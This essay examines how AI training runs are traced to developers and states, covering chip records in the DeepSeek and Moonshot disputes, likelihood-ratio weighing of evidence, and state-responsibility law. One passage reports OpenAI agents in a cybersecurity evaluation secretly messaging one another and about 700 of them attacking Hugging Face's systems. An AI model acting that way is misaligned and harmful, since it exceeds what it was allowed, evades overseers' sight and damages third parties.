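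The open-weight model would still have come from a large run, so investigators could use hardware records to look for its original developer. Those records would be less useful for tracing later versions, because anyone who copies the weights can change them and publish the result without another large cluster. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around 1 TB, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and a few GPUs are enough to run one.

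## How the records fared on DeepSeek and Moonshot

DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their models under their own names, so nobody needs chip records to find out who trained them. Reporters, US officials and researchers have instead used records to investigate which chips the two companies had, where the chips were, and how the companies got them.

### DeepSeek's own account of V3

In *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024), DeepSeek says it trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. It puts the whole job at 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days with every chip running.

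Only DeepSeek has the logs behind those figures, but an outsider can check whether they fit together. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people doubt them, and that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as V3, for similar or worse performance. The amount of arithmetic explains nearly all of that gap. DeepSeek reports 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, or about 3.3e24 FLOP by the usual formula. Meta reports 3.8e25 FLOP, 11.5 times as much. V3 therefore took about as many hours as a model of its design should, unless DeepSeek understated the number of tokens.

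This check can't show that the chips were H800s. An H800 calculates as fast as an H100 and differs mainly in its slower links to other chips, so a run on 2,048 H100s could have produced much the same figures. The paper has a long section on training infrastructure, which includes ways to make communication between chips more efficient and advice on better communication hardware. This is weak evidence for H800s, because engineers with faster links would also want to reduce communication when training at this scale.

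Some later versions of these figures are wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* attributes the 2,048 chips to R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built from V3. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) includes a test statement that gives the chip-hours as 2,788 million, a thousand times too many. An investigator who used either figure to search a provider's billing records would be looking for the wrong job.

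Outside estimates of DeepSeek's total stock were far higher. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said in a television interview that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis also estimated a total of about 50,000 Hopper chips, but thought that only about 10,000 were H100s, another 10,000 were H800s, and most of the rest were H20s, which Nvidia could then sell to China. Neither Wang nor SemiAnalysis published documents that outsiders could check.

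A company can own 50,000 chips and train one model on 2,048 of them, so these estimates don't contradict DeepSeek's account. DeepSeek could have bought most of its chips legally if SemiAnalysis's figures are right, but almost none if Wang's are, because the United States restricted H100 sales to China before Nvidia had shipped many. V3's weights can't be used to tell which estimate is right, since H800s and H100s leave the same trace in them.

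### Two claims about smuggled Blackwells

In December 2025 The Information reported, citing six unnamed people, that DeepSeek was using several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips to develop its next model. According to Tom's Hardware, shell companies bought enough servers to fill whole data centres in Southeast Asia and set them up properly so that they would pass inspection by the server makers' contractors. Smugglers then allegedly took the sites apart and moved the servers to China. Tom's Hardware mentions suitcases, while The Decoder reports that dealers moved the hardware through customs under false pretences. A complete eight-chip server weighs well over 100 kg, so suitcases could have carried only parts.

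Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it had seen no substantiation of such "phantom datacenters" and had received no tips about them. It called such smuggling far-fetched but said it pursued any tip. Nvidia's statement is weak evidence against a scheme designed to pass inspection. The idea has also seemed less far-fetched since March 2026, when US prosecutors alleged in the Super Micro case that dummy servers had fooled inspectors, though the published accounts of that case don't connect it to DeepSeek.

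An investigator could test the Southeast Asia story if she knew the sites, but neither account names one. If the story is true, each site would have drawn power while contractors tested the servers and almost none afterwards, and a return visit a few months later would have found an empty hall.

In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells, a claim that Deccan Herald and others carried. According to Tech Digest, the official said the chips might be in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but would not explain how the US government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained them. Nvidia declined to comment. Inner Mongolia is about twice the size of France, so an analyst with satellite images had no specific place to look. The building could also be small, since the estimates for DeepSeek-V4-Pro imply a cluster of only 4 to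 5 MW.

The official's claim about the type of chip was easier to test, because DeepSeek released V4 two months later.

### Huawei chips and the V4 models

When DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, it said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. According to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026), Reuters later reported that Ascend chips had done some of the training. This could mean the main run on trillions of tokens or the much smaller amount of work that follows it, and Huawei's announcement did not specify which.

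In July a transcript of a private meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors spread online. In it, Liang reportedly says that DeepSeek's allocation is about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he equates to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek had paused a further fundraising round and that Liang was frustrated that the discussion had become public. Bloomberg's report suggests that the transcript came from a real meeting, but it doesn't confirm the wording.

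Cunningham checked the comparison against chip specifications and measured performance. He considers a ratio of four to one reasonable for answering users' questions. For training a leading model, he estimates that one GB300 does the work of eight to ten Ascends, so 16,000 Ascends would equal 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s. Unemployment Labs' best estimate for V4-Pro is 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for two to three months, while *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* gives the study's figure as 3,000. The Huawei chips could have done the same work in roughly two to six months, so capacity alone doesn't rule them out. But Liang refers to Huawei's new 950 series, and many of those chips may have arrived after DeepSeek finished V4's main run.

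Cunningham concludes that the Huawei fleet could plausibly serve DeepSeek's current users and handle much of the later training. He doesn't think this shows that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for V4's main training run.

The Blackwell trace in DeepSeek-V4-Flash is better evidence on that point, because it means the model's training very probably began on Nvidia hardware. DeepSeek could still have used Huawei chips for some of the later training. At the end of July, for example, it released an improved V4-Flash that differed from the April version only in having more post-training. Even if DeepSeek did all of that extra post-training on Huawei's Ascend chips, the weights would probably still contain the Blackwell trace.

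The trace in V4-Pro points to the same generation of chip that the official and The Information's sources described, and it doesn't depend on what any of them knew. But the sources said that smugglers preferred eight-chip servers, and the trace matches the GB series, which usually comes in racks of 72. If the sources are right and the trace is accurate, DeepSeek also got Blackwells some other way.

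Whether anyone broke the export rules depends largely on where DeepSeek's chips were, and nobody has published independent evidence of that. *DeepSeek Used Nvidia's Blackwell Chips to Train AI Models Says US Official* quotes the official saying "we're not shipping Blackwells to China", and The Vanguard relays Unemployment Labs' finding that no one has reported a US licence for such sales to these companies. Someone probably broke the rules if the chips were in China, but perhaps nobody did if DeepSeek rented them in Malaysia before the November 2026 rule. The Vanguard also reports that B300s were found exposed on the network of China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, which is evidence of Blackwells in China but not of DeepSeek using them.

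### The White House accusation against Moonshot

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026. Five days later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to help develop K3 and had acquired servers with GB300 chips. Exame's *Casa Branca acusa chinesa do Kimi K3 de burlar sanções* (2026) notes that he published no evidence.

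Press accounts differ on what he said about Thailand. AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* reports him as saying that Moonshot acquired the servers and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". According to Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, Moonshot acquired servers and also accessed similar hardware in Thailand, which would leave open whether the acquired servers were in China. The word "acquired" also matters because Moonshot has its headquarters in Beijing, so buying GB300s would probably have required a US licence even in Thailand, whereas renting time on another company's machines might not have.

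A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the comments "entirely unfounded". Moonshot did not immediately respond. It later denied the distillation claim, according to a Romanian article from Antena 3 CNN based on CNN's reporting. Moonshot doesn't seem to have publicly answered the claim about Thailand.

Outsiders could not test the claim about chips at the time, because Moonshot was not due to publish K3's weights until 27 July. The weights carried the trace of the GB series. That trace doesn't distinguish the GB300 from other chips in the series, but a match with the older Hopper chips would have contradicted Kratsios. I think this makes it fairly likely that Kratsios had real information about the hardware. The result is not evidence about whether the chips were in Thailand.

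### Four accounts of Kimi K3's chips

Reporters published two more accounts before the end of July, and neither matches Kratsios's.

| Account | Chips | Number | Where Moonshot got them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kratsios, 22 July | GB300 | Not given | "Acquired"; at least some use in Thailand |
| The Information, late July | Blackwells in eight-chip servers | Not given | At least two Chinese cloud providers |
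| Bloomberg, end of July | H200s, which Alibaba disputes | About 20,000 | Alibaba's cloud |
| Unemployment Labs, November | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–3,000 (its best estimate); 4,500 in press reports of the study | Unknown |

All four could be true if Moonshot used different chips for different stages of the work. Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock At Near Two-Month Highs* describes the Alibaba chips as both training and running the Kimi models. A source familiar with Moonshot's procurement also confirmed to Bloomberg that the company could get Blackwells through Southeast Asia, but left it unclear whether Moonshot rented them legally or bought them without permission. Moonshot and Nvidia declined to comment on the arrangement.

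But the Alibaba cluster could also have done the main run alone. Cunningham estimates K3's pre-training at about 2.4e25 FLOP, assuming Moonshot used as many tokens as Meituan did for its LongCat model. At 35 per cent utilisation, 20,000 H200s would take about 40 days. In that case a Blackwell machine might only have generated the starting weights. Alibaba's allocation records for the spring of 2026 would probably show which account is right, but no outsider has seen them.

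The US government may be better able than reporters to get such records from companies under American jurisdiction. In July, Schwartz, a reporter at The Information, wrote that BIS was formally investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese firms had access to advanced US chips.

### A loan filing that named Moonshot

On 10 November Bloomberg reported on Chinese loan papers that named Moonshot as the customer for 32 Super Micro servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, a computing hub in western China. According to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026), the servers belonged to Lingmeixin, a Beijing company whose website describes it as a distributor of DJI drones. Lingmeixin had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. It borrowed 200 million yuan ($30 million) from a Beijing bank, using the servers and its contract with Moonshot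 as security. The rental was worth 432 million yuan, or about $2 million a server, which Bloomberg estimated was roughly 350 per cent above the going US rate.

These papers cover more of the chain than any other public record in either dispute, because they identify the chips, the site, the owner and the customer. But they don't link the chips to K3. Moonshot allegedly signed the deal in August, after it had released the model. At eight chips each, the servers would also hold only 256 chips, 6 to 13 per cent of the 2,000 to 4,500 estimated for K3.

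Moonshot disputes the papers. 何 quotes its statement to Bloomberg that it currently has no commercial relationship with Lingmeixin and never took part in, authorised or knew about the loan. Moonshot may be right, because a borrower seeking a larger loan has a reason to invent a famous tenant, in which case the registry accurately recorded a false claim. But the statement, as quoted, covers only the present relationship and the loan, so it doesn't rule out that Moonshot rented servers in August. Nvidia and Super Micro both said they don't do business with the firms involved.

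The bank filed the papers on 6 August, two days after it signed the loan agreements. Bloomberg asked Moonshot, Lingmeixin and the bank for comment on 3 November, and afterwards the database entry no longer mentioned Moonshot. Someone may have corrected a mistake or removed an embarrassing fact. The bank could probably show which, since it should have the contract it accepted as security and could check whether any rent arrived. The case suggests that an investigator should save a copy of a registry entry before asking anyone about it.

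Other loan filings are too vague to support even this much. China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026) relays a Reuters review of filings by other Chinese companies. One filing describes 128 servers with 1,024 processors and gives their computing power as "989 PFLOPs". That is close to the total for 1,024 Hopper chips, which each peak at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. But the H100, H200 and H800 all have that peak, so the figure can't be used to tell a lawfully bought H800 from a smuggled H100.

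By early November Moonshot was reportedly looking for Nvidia chips in Europe as well. Hess (2026) pointed out in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that American law did not then stop cloud providers from selling computing power to Chinese companies. BIS announced its remote-access rule nine days later. If a European provider now needs new chips to serve Moonshot above the rule's limit, the seller's licence application should name the customer.

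### Models that arrive without a developer's name

In both disputes, investigators started with a named company. No one appears to have publicly identified an unknown developer from chip sales, cloud records, electricity use or a hardware trace. Investigators have had few occasions to try, because most developers want credit for their models.

Companies sometimes test a model in public under a code name. In March 2026 a model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models. Many users thought it was DeepSeek's next release. About a week later Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, said it was a test version of its own MiMo-V2-Pro. The month before, Zhipu had said that another anonymous model, Pony Alpha, was its GLM-5.

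Users had only Hunter Alpha's answers, with no weights to examine for a hardware trace, and many guessed the wrong company. OpenRouter presumably knew who was behind the model, because it had to send requests to someone's servers. An investigator with a court order would have done better to start with OpenRouter than with chip invoices, although the company that runs a model isn't always the one that trained it. Anyone who had saved Hunter Alpha's answers could also easily check Xiaomi's claim by comparing them with MiMo-V2-Pro's.

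Account records have also supported accusations against known developers. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fake accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with its Claude models, according to AsiaOne. Hamit gives Moonshot's share as more than 3.4 million. Anthropic was accusing competitors, and outsiders would need to see its account records to judge the claim. The February figures also don't show that Moonshot distilled Fable. Hamit reports that some experts doubted Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities because the two were released so close together.

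On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that its systems had been attacked from 11 to 13 July. Four days later OpenAI found from its own records that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had probably made the attack during a cybersecurity evaluation. In August METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published an independent investigation. It found that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

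OpenAI's admission is strong evidence because it damaged the company and because METR published its own account. The attack was also easier to trace than a training run, since OpenAI had to find out whether its agents had attacked one known target on three known days, and it had logs of what they did. Hugging Face could see the intrusion, but without OpenAI's help it would probably have needed a court order to learn which company was running the agents.

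DeepSeek could do much to settle the argument over V4 in the same way, by letting an outside auditor compare its training logs with the serial numbers of its chips, and Moonshot could do the same for K3. Neither appears to have offered, and an American court probably couldn't force them to, because China restricts giving data to foreign authorities.

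## Weighing the evidence against a firm or a state

Unless a developer opens its logs, an investigator has to work with partial records, such as a type of chip, a lease or an anonymous quotation. Forensic scientists combine this kind of evidence using likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the probability of finding a piece of evidence if the suspect did the act, divided by the probability of finding it if the suspect did not. Evidence with a ratio of 1 doesn't help either way, and a ratio below 1 counts in the suspect's favour. The investigator starts with the odds before she has any evidence and multiplies them by the ratio for each new piece:

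new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The review *What is the best way to present LRs* (2025) reports that the vast majority of experts in forensic statistics support using likelihood ratios, but that existing research doesn't settle how best to present them.

### An invented case with forty suspects

Suppose someone publishes a model anonymously, and forty firms had enough chips to train it. With no other evidence, the odds that any one of those firms trained it are 1 to 39.

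The model's weights contain a hardware trace from a type of chip that ten of the forty firms have, including the suspect. The trace would match the suspect's chips if the suspect trained the model, and would match by coincidence about one time in four if it didn't, so the likelihood ratio is about 4. The investigator then finds that the suspect leased a cluster of the right size for the right months. She thinks she would find such a lease 90 per cent of the time if the suspect trained the model. Because firms also lease clusters for other work, she thinks she would find one 10 per cent of the time if it didn't, which gives a ratio of 9.

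| Evidence | Ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 to 39 | 2.5% |
| Type of chip | 4 | 4 to 39 | 9% |
| Lease | 9 | 36 to 39 | 48% |
| Press report based on the lease | 1 | 36 to 39 | 48% |
| Same press report, wrongly counted as new | 9 | 324 to 39 | 89% |

The ratio of 4 is rounded. Nine of the other 39 firms have the chip, so the exact ratio is 39/9, or about 4.33, which makes the odds after the lease exactly even.

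Together, the chip and the lease are 36 times more probable if the suspect trained the model than if it didn't, but the suspect is still about as likely to be innocent as guilty. *Forensic Science Activities* (2026), the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, warns against confusing these two figures, a mistake known as the prosecutor's fallacy. It advises experts to explain how strongly their findings support one account over another, and to leave the wider judgement to the court. *Communicating Forensic Findings*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes European guidance that makes the same distinction.

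The result depends on the investigator's guess about what share of innocent firms would have a similar lease. If the share is 30 per cent, the lease's likelihood ratio falls to 3 and the probability that the suspect trained the model falls to 24 per cent. When data are limited, the Regulator recommends giving only an order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred times". Across that range, the probability runs from 20 to 72 per cent.

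### Evidence from the same source

A press report about a suspect's lease adds nothing to the lease itself, because the newspaper would have published the same article whether or not the suspect trained the model. A useful test is whether the second piece of evidence would still exist if the first were forged. Many of the articles about DeepSeek and Moonshot fail this test because they repeat a single outlet's report.

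If the reporter had also found an engineer who worked on the run, the engineer's account would be new evidence. With a likelihood ratio of 5, it would raise the probability from 48 to 82 per cent.

The lease and the hardware trace can also overlap as evidence. If the investigator knows that the suspect has the right type of chip only because the lease mentions it, she must calculate the lease's likelihood ratio among firms that have that chip. Otherwise she will count the chip match twice.

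### Suspects missing from the list

The calculation assumes that one of the forty firms trained the model. The real developer may have used smuggled chips or rented through a shell company, so the investigator may never have considered it. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the developer isn't on the list, the suspect's odds start at 1 to 49 and end at 36 to 49, a probability of 42 per cent. If the chance is 50 per cent, the suspect's final probability is 31 per cent.

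Ruling out other firms strengthens the case against the suspect, but the developer may still be missing from the list. If the investigator cleared five of the nine other firms with the right chip, the probability that the suspect trained the model would rise to 69 per cent, assuming the list was complete. If she cleared all nine, but there was initially a 20 per cent chance that the developer wasn't on the list, the probability would be only about 78 per cent.

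Excluding a firm is often easier than naming one, because a single solid contradiction, such as too little power across all its sites, is enough. Naming a firm requires a complete chain of evidence and a reason to think that nobody else fits. The Forensic Science Regulator likewise lists exclusion as a main use for categorical opinions, in which an expert gives a definite answer rather than a degree of support.

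### Innocent explanations

An innocent explanation weakens the evidence by making it more likely that an innocent firm would have the same records. For example, a firm that regularly sublets computing capacity might have a matching lease 45 per cent of the time without training anything. The lease's likelihood ratio would then be 2 instead of 9, and the probability that the firm ran the training would be 17 per cent.

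| Innocent explanation | Why the records still point to the suspect | What could rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| It rented the capacity to someone else | Its name is on the lease | No subleases or incoming rent; logins by its own staff |
| It resold the chips | Its name is on the original invoice | Serial numbers read at its own site during the run |
| A subsidiary acted alone | The companies share a parent, and perhaps a bank account | Budget approvals and messages from the parent |
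| Someone else used its account | The provider's customer file names it | Login addresses and payments that match its normal business |
| Someone else made the starting weights | The weights contain a seed or layout it has used before | Its own configuration files and early checkpoints |

Some of these explanations are less plausible for larger runs. A thief could use a stolen account to fine-tune a model on a few servers over a weekend. A company is much less likely to overlook someone using 3,700 chips for 90 days and adding about $22 million to its bill.

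Reused starting weights can explain a surviving seed in a model of any size, because fine-tuned models inherit them and a partner can supply them. An investigator should therefore compare the model with published ones before treating the seed as evidence against the company that first used it.

The Regulator's guidance separates the questions of where a trace came from, what someone did, and whether that was an offence. A hardware trace can help answer the first by showing what kind of chip produced the starting values. The second, whether the suspect trained the model, also depends on the other records. A court decides the third, whether the suspect broke export law.

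### Planted records

A rival could plant evidence to incriminate a firm, or a developer could plant it to shift blame. Anyone can draft a lease, and a borrower can name a famous tenant in a loan filing. Someone who knows a company's usual random seed can initialize a new model with it.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that someone would plant a matching lease on an innocent suspect. The chance of finding a matching lease if the suspect is innocent then rises from 10 to 19 per cent, the likelihood ratio falls to 4.7, and the probability that the suspect is responsible for the run falls from 48 to 33 per cent.

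Experience with cyberattacks suggests that states may be reluctant to frame one another. In SC Magazine's *Nation-state actors not keen on false flag cyberattacks*, Kevin Mandia, chief executive of the security company Mandiant, argued that a modern state may not want everyone else to start framing others. But planted evidence can be useful even if it doesn't fool experts. The Cipher Brief's *False Flags in Cyberspace* points out that such evidence may be meant to make the public doubt an accusation, which weakens political support for a response.

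*Toward Practical Cyber Counter Deception* suggests questions for an "analysis of competing hypotheses", in which analysts list every plausible explanation, including deception, and look for evidence that contradicts each one. The paper argues that analysts with more training in spotting deception may be worse at spotting it in cyberspace, because the physical clues they rely on are missing.

Some of the records used to attribute a training run are physical, which makes them hard to fake. To fake a 5 MW run in a utility's meter data, someone would have to use about 11 GWh of electricity or alter the utility's records. Investigators should give these records more weight, especially when separate companies hold them and no company has a reason to help the accuser.

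### From the firm to the state

US export rules and international law treat the step from a firm to a state very differently.

The ultimate-parent test in the November 2026 remote-access rule depends only on a headquarters address, so a company can meet the test even if the government there has never contacted it. This makes the rule practical to enforce, since a supplier can usually check a company register but can't investigate who gives a customer its orders.

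The main statement of the law on state responsibility is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a UN body of legal experts. A state is responsible for an act only if the act is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The articles attribute an act to a state in several ways, of which three matter most here:

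- **State organs (article 4):** the act of a ministry, army, court or local government is an act of the state.
- **Delegated authority (article 5):** the act of a body that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority counts if the body was using that authority at the time.
- **Instructions, direction or control (article 8):** a private group's act counts if the state instructed the group to do it, or directed or controlled it.

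The location of a firm's headquarters doesn't meet any of these tests. The commentary, reprinted in the United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012), explains that a state could in theory be responsible for everyone linked to it by nationality or incorporation. International law rejects this approach because people and companies often act on their own behalf.

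Even state ownership of a company is not enough to attribute the company's conduct to the state. The commentary cites a case in which a tribunal did not attribute a state-owned oil company's seizure of property to Iran, because there was no proof that Iran had used its ownership to direct the seizure. *State responsibility for acts of SOEs*, from the Berne Union, an association of export-credit insurers, likewise calls mere ownership or control of shares "insufficient".

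#### How much control a state must have

In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered whether the United States was responsible for abuses by the contras, a rebel force it had supported in Nicaragua. The court found that heavy subsidies and general control were not enough. Responsibility required effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place.

In 1999 the appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test of "overall control", under which a state must do more than finance and equip an armed group but need not control each operation. The Commission's commentary notes that the tribunal was deciding which rules of war applied in an individual's trial, not whether a state was responsible. A government accused of directing a training run would probably argue for the stricter test.

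#### Records that could meet the tests

| Record | Test | How much it shows |
|---|---|---|
| A customer file naming an army research institute, which directed the run | State organ | Probably enough, even if the institute exceeded its orders |
| A law giving a company public powers, and proof that it trained the model to carry them out | Delegated authority | Enough, but few training runs are likely to fit |
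| An official order to train this model | Instructions | Strong |
| Officials choosing the data, approving the budget and deciding on release | Direction or control | Strong if they had the final say |
| Grants, state shareholdings or cheap electricity | Control | Weak without evidence of orders |

State funding is mainly a lead that helps the investigator identify which ministry to look at. The grant agreement may contain specifications or reporting duties that show who was in charge. A state laboratory's name on a lease is stronger evidence, but the laboratory may have let a private company use its allocation. A public university may not count as a state organ, depending partly on the country's own law.

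The state must also have controlled the act that caused the harm. If a ministry orders a general-purpose model and a criminal later uses it in a cyberattack, the order doesn't make the attack the state's act. The state might still be responsible for failing to prevent the attack if it had a duty to do so and took no reasonable steps.

The largest gap in a case against a state may currently be the lack of an international obligation that a training run would breach. No known treaty limits the size of the models that states may train, and breaking American export rules isn't in itself a breach of international law. Proving that a state directed a run would matter more if countries agreed on such limits, or if the state used the model to do something already unlawful.

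### How much proof each use needs

The evidence an investigator needs depends on its intended use. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin (2016) notes that a defender facing a cyberattack may only need to identify a machine, while a government considering retaliation needs to know who was ultimately responsible.

| Use | Usual standard | What the 48 per cent case could support |
|---|---|---|
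| Newspaper report | Editors' own rules and libel law | A report on the lease and the chip match, with the firm's reply, but not a claim that it trained the model |
| US Entity List | Reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that a company has acted or may act against US security or foreign policy interests | Possibly a listing, if the lease or chips raise concerns of their own |
| US criminal charge | Probable cause to indict; proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict | Perhaps an indictment in theory, but not a conviction |
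| Government accusation | No fixed legal standard | An inquiry or private questions to the other government |

A newspaper can publish less certain findings if it separates what its documents show from what it infers. Libel law gives it a reason to make that distinction. If it also publishes the documents, readers can judge the evidence.

An Entity List decision is about risk, so officials don't have to prove that a company trained a particular model. A committee of government departments can add a company by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove it, which makes mistakes hard to correct. According to WilmerHale, the November rule also lets BIS act less publicly by telling individual companies that they need a licence to send specified items to certain people or places.

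Criminal charges usually concern exports or false statements rather than training. Prosecutors may not need to identify the model, but they generally have to prove what the defendants knew. US Justice Department policy is to charge someone only if the admissible evidence will probably be enough to convict, a much higher standard than probable cause.

Public accusations against states have the loosest rules and possibly the most serious consequences. *ICD 203*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's standard for US intelligence analysis, requires analysts to explain their uncertainty and weigh a source's motives and possible deception. It also sets terms for probability, under which 48 per cent is a "roughly even chance" and 89 per cent is "very likely". Counting the press report twice would therefore change the wording of the assessment as well as the number.

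Analysts must also state their confidence in the basis for a judgement, which is separate from the judgement's probability. The 48 per cent figure deserves low confidence because it rests on guessed ratios. But according to a research paper from National Intelligence University, the directive never defined confidence levels, so agencies use them inconsistently, and "high confidence" from two agencies may not mean the same thing.

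Officials don't always pass this uncertainty on to the public. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, a study by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that officials mentioned evidence in only some accusations and gave a level of confidence or probability in only a few. One speaker quoted by SC Magazine said that a statement from the White House podium naming an attacker means "100 percent" confidence. Outsiders can't check whether that confidence is justified unless the government publishes some of its evidence.

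For disputes between states, the commentary quotes a claims tribunal's requirement to identify the actors and their links to the state "with reasonable certainty". Accusing a state of directing a training run should probably require at least that much certainty, because the accused government may retaliate.

### Who could put the records together

No single organisation has all the necessary records. BIS receives licence applications and can ask chip sellers for their customer checks. Prosecutors can demand provider records from companies within their jurisdiction and offer defendants plea deals. Nvidia and the server makers can match serial numbers to sales, and independent researchers can examine published weights. Intelligence agencies may have intercepted messages, which are probably where any evidence of a state's orders would be found.

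The US government is best placed to combine these records, at least for American chips, but it has an interest in showing that its export rules work or need strengthening. A joint investigation with Singapore or Malaysia would have better access to local records and more credibility abroad. Investigators of cyberattacks have worked on similar problems for longer, but they still have no standard method or common scale of confidence that such a team could adopt.

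Many of the other record holders have interests too. Developers want to protect their reputations, chip makers want to keep selling, and AI companies may want tighter restrictions on their competitors. Heim and colleagues point out that governments often rely on AI companies' own reports, which may be unreliable because the companies have growing incentives to obscure the results.

Interested parties can still provide good evidence, especially when it harms them. A firm that didn't train a model would rarely admit to training it, so an admission has a very high likelihood ratio. A denial has a ratio close to 1 because guilty and innocent firms both tend to deny accusations. If 95 per cent of guilty firms and 99 per cent of innocent ones would deny it, a denial lowers the 48 per cent probability in the example to 47 per cent. A refusal to show training logs is also weak evidence, because an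 innocent firm may want to protect trade secrets or be legally barred from sharing data.

Secret intelligence is harder to weigh because outsiders can't tell whether it is independent of the public evidence. An official who says the government has secret proof against the suspect may be relying on a lease that a newspaper has already reported. The official could help by saying whether the intelligence came from a separate source, even without naming that source.

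Prosecutors can make only limited use of secret evidence in a criminal trial. US courts can let them replace classified documents with summaries, but only if the defendant can still mount a fair defence. If the judge orders disclosure, the government may have to drop the charge to protect its source. The government could still add the company to the Entity List, because the committee that decides on listings can consider classified evidence without publishing it.
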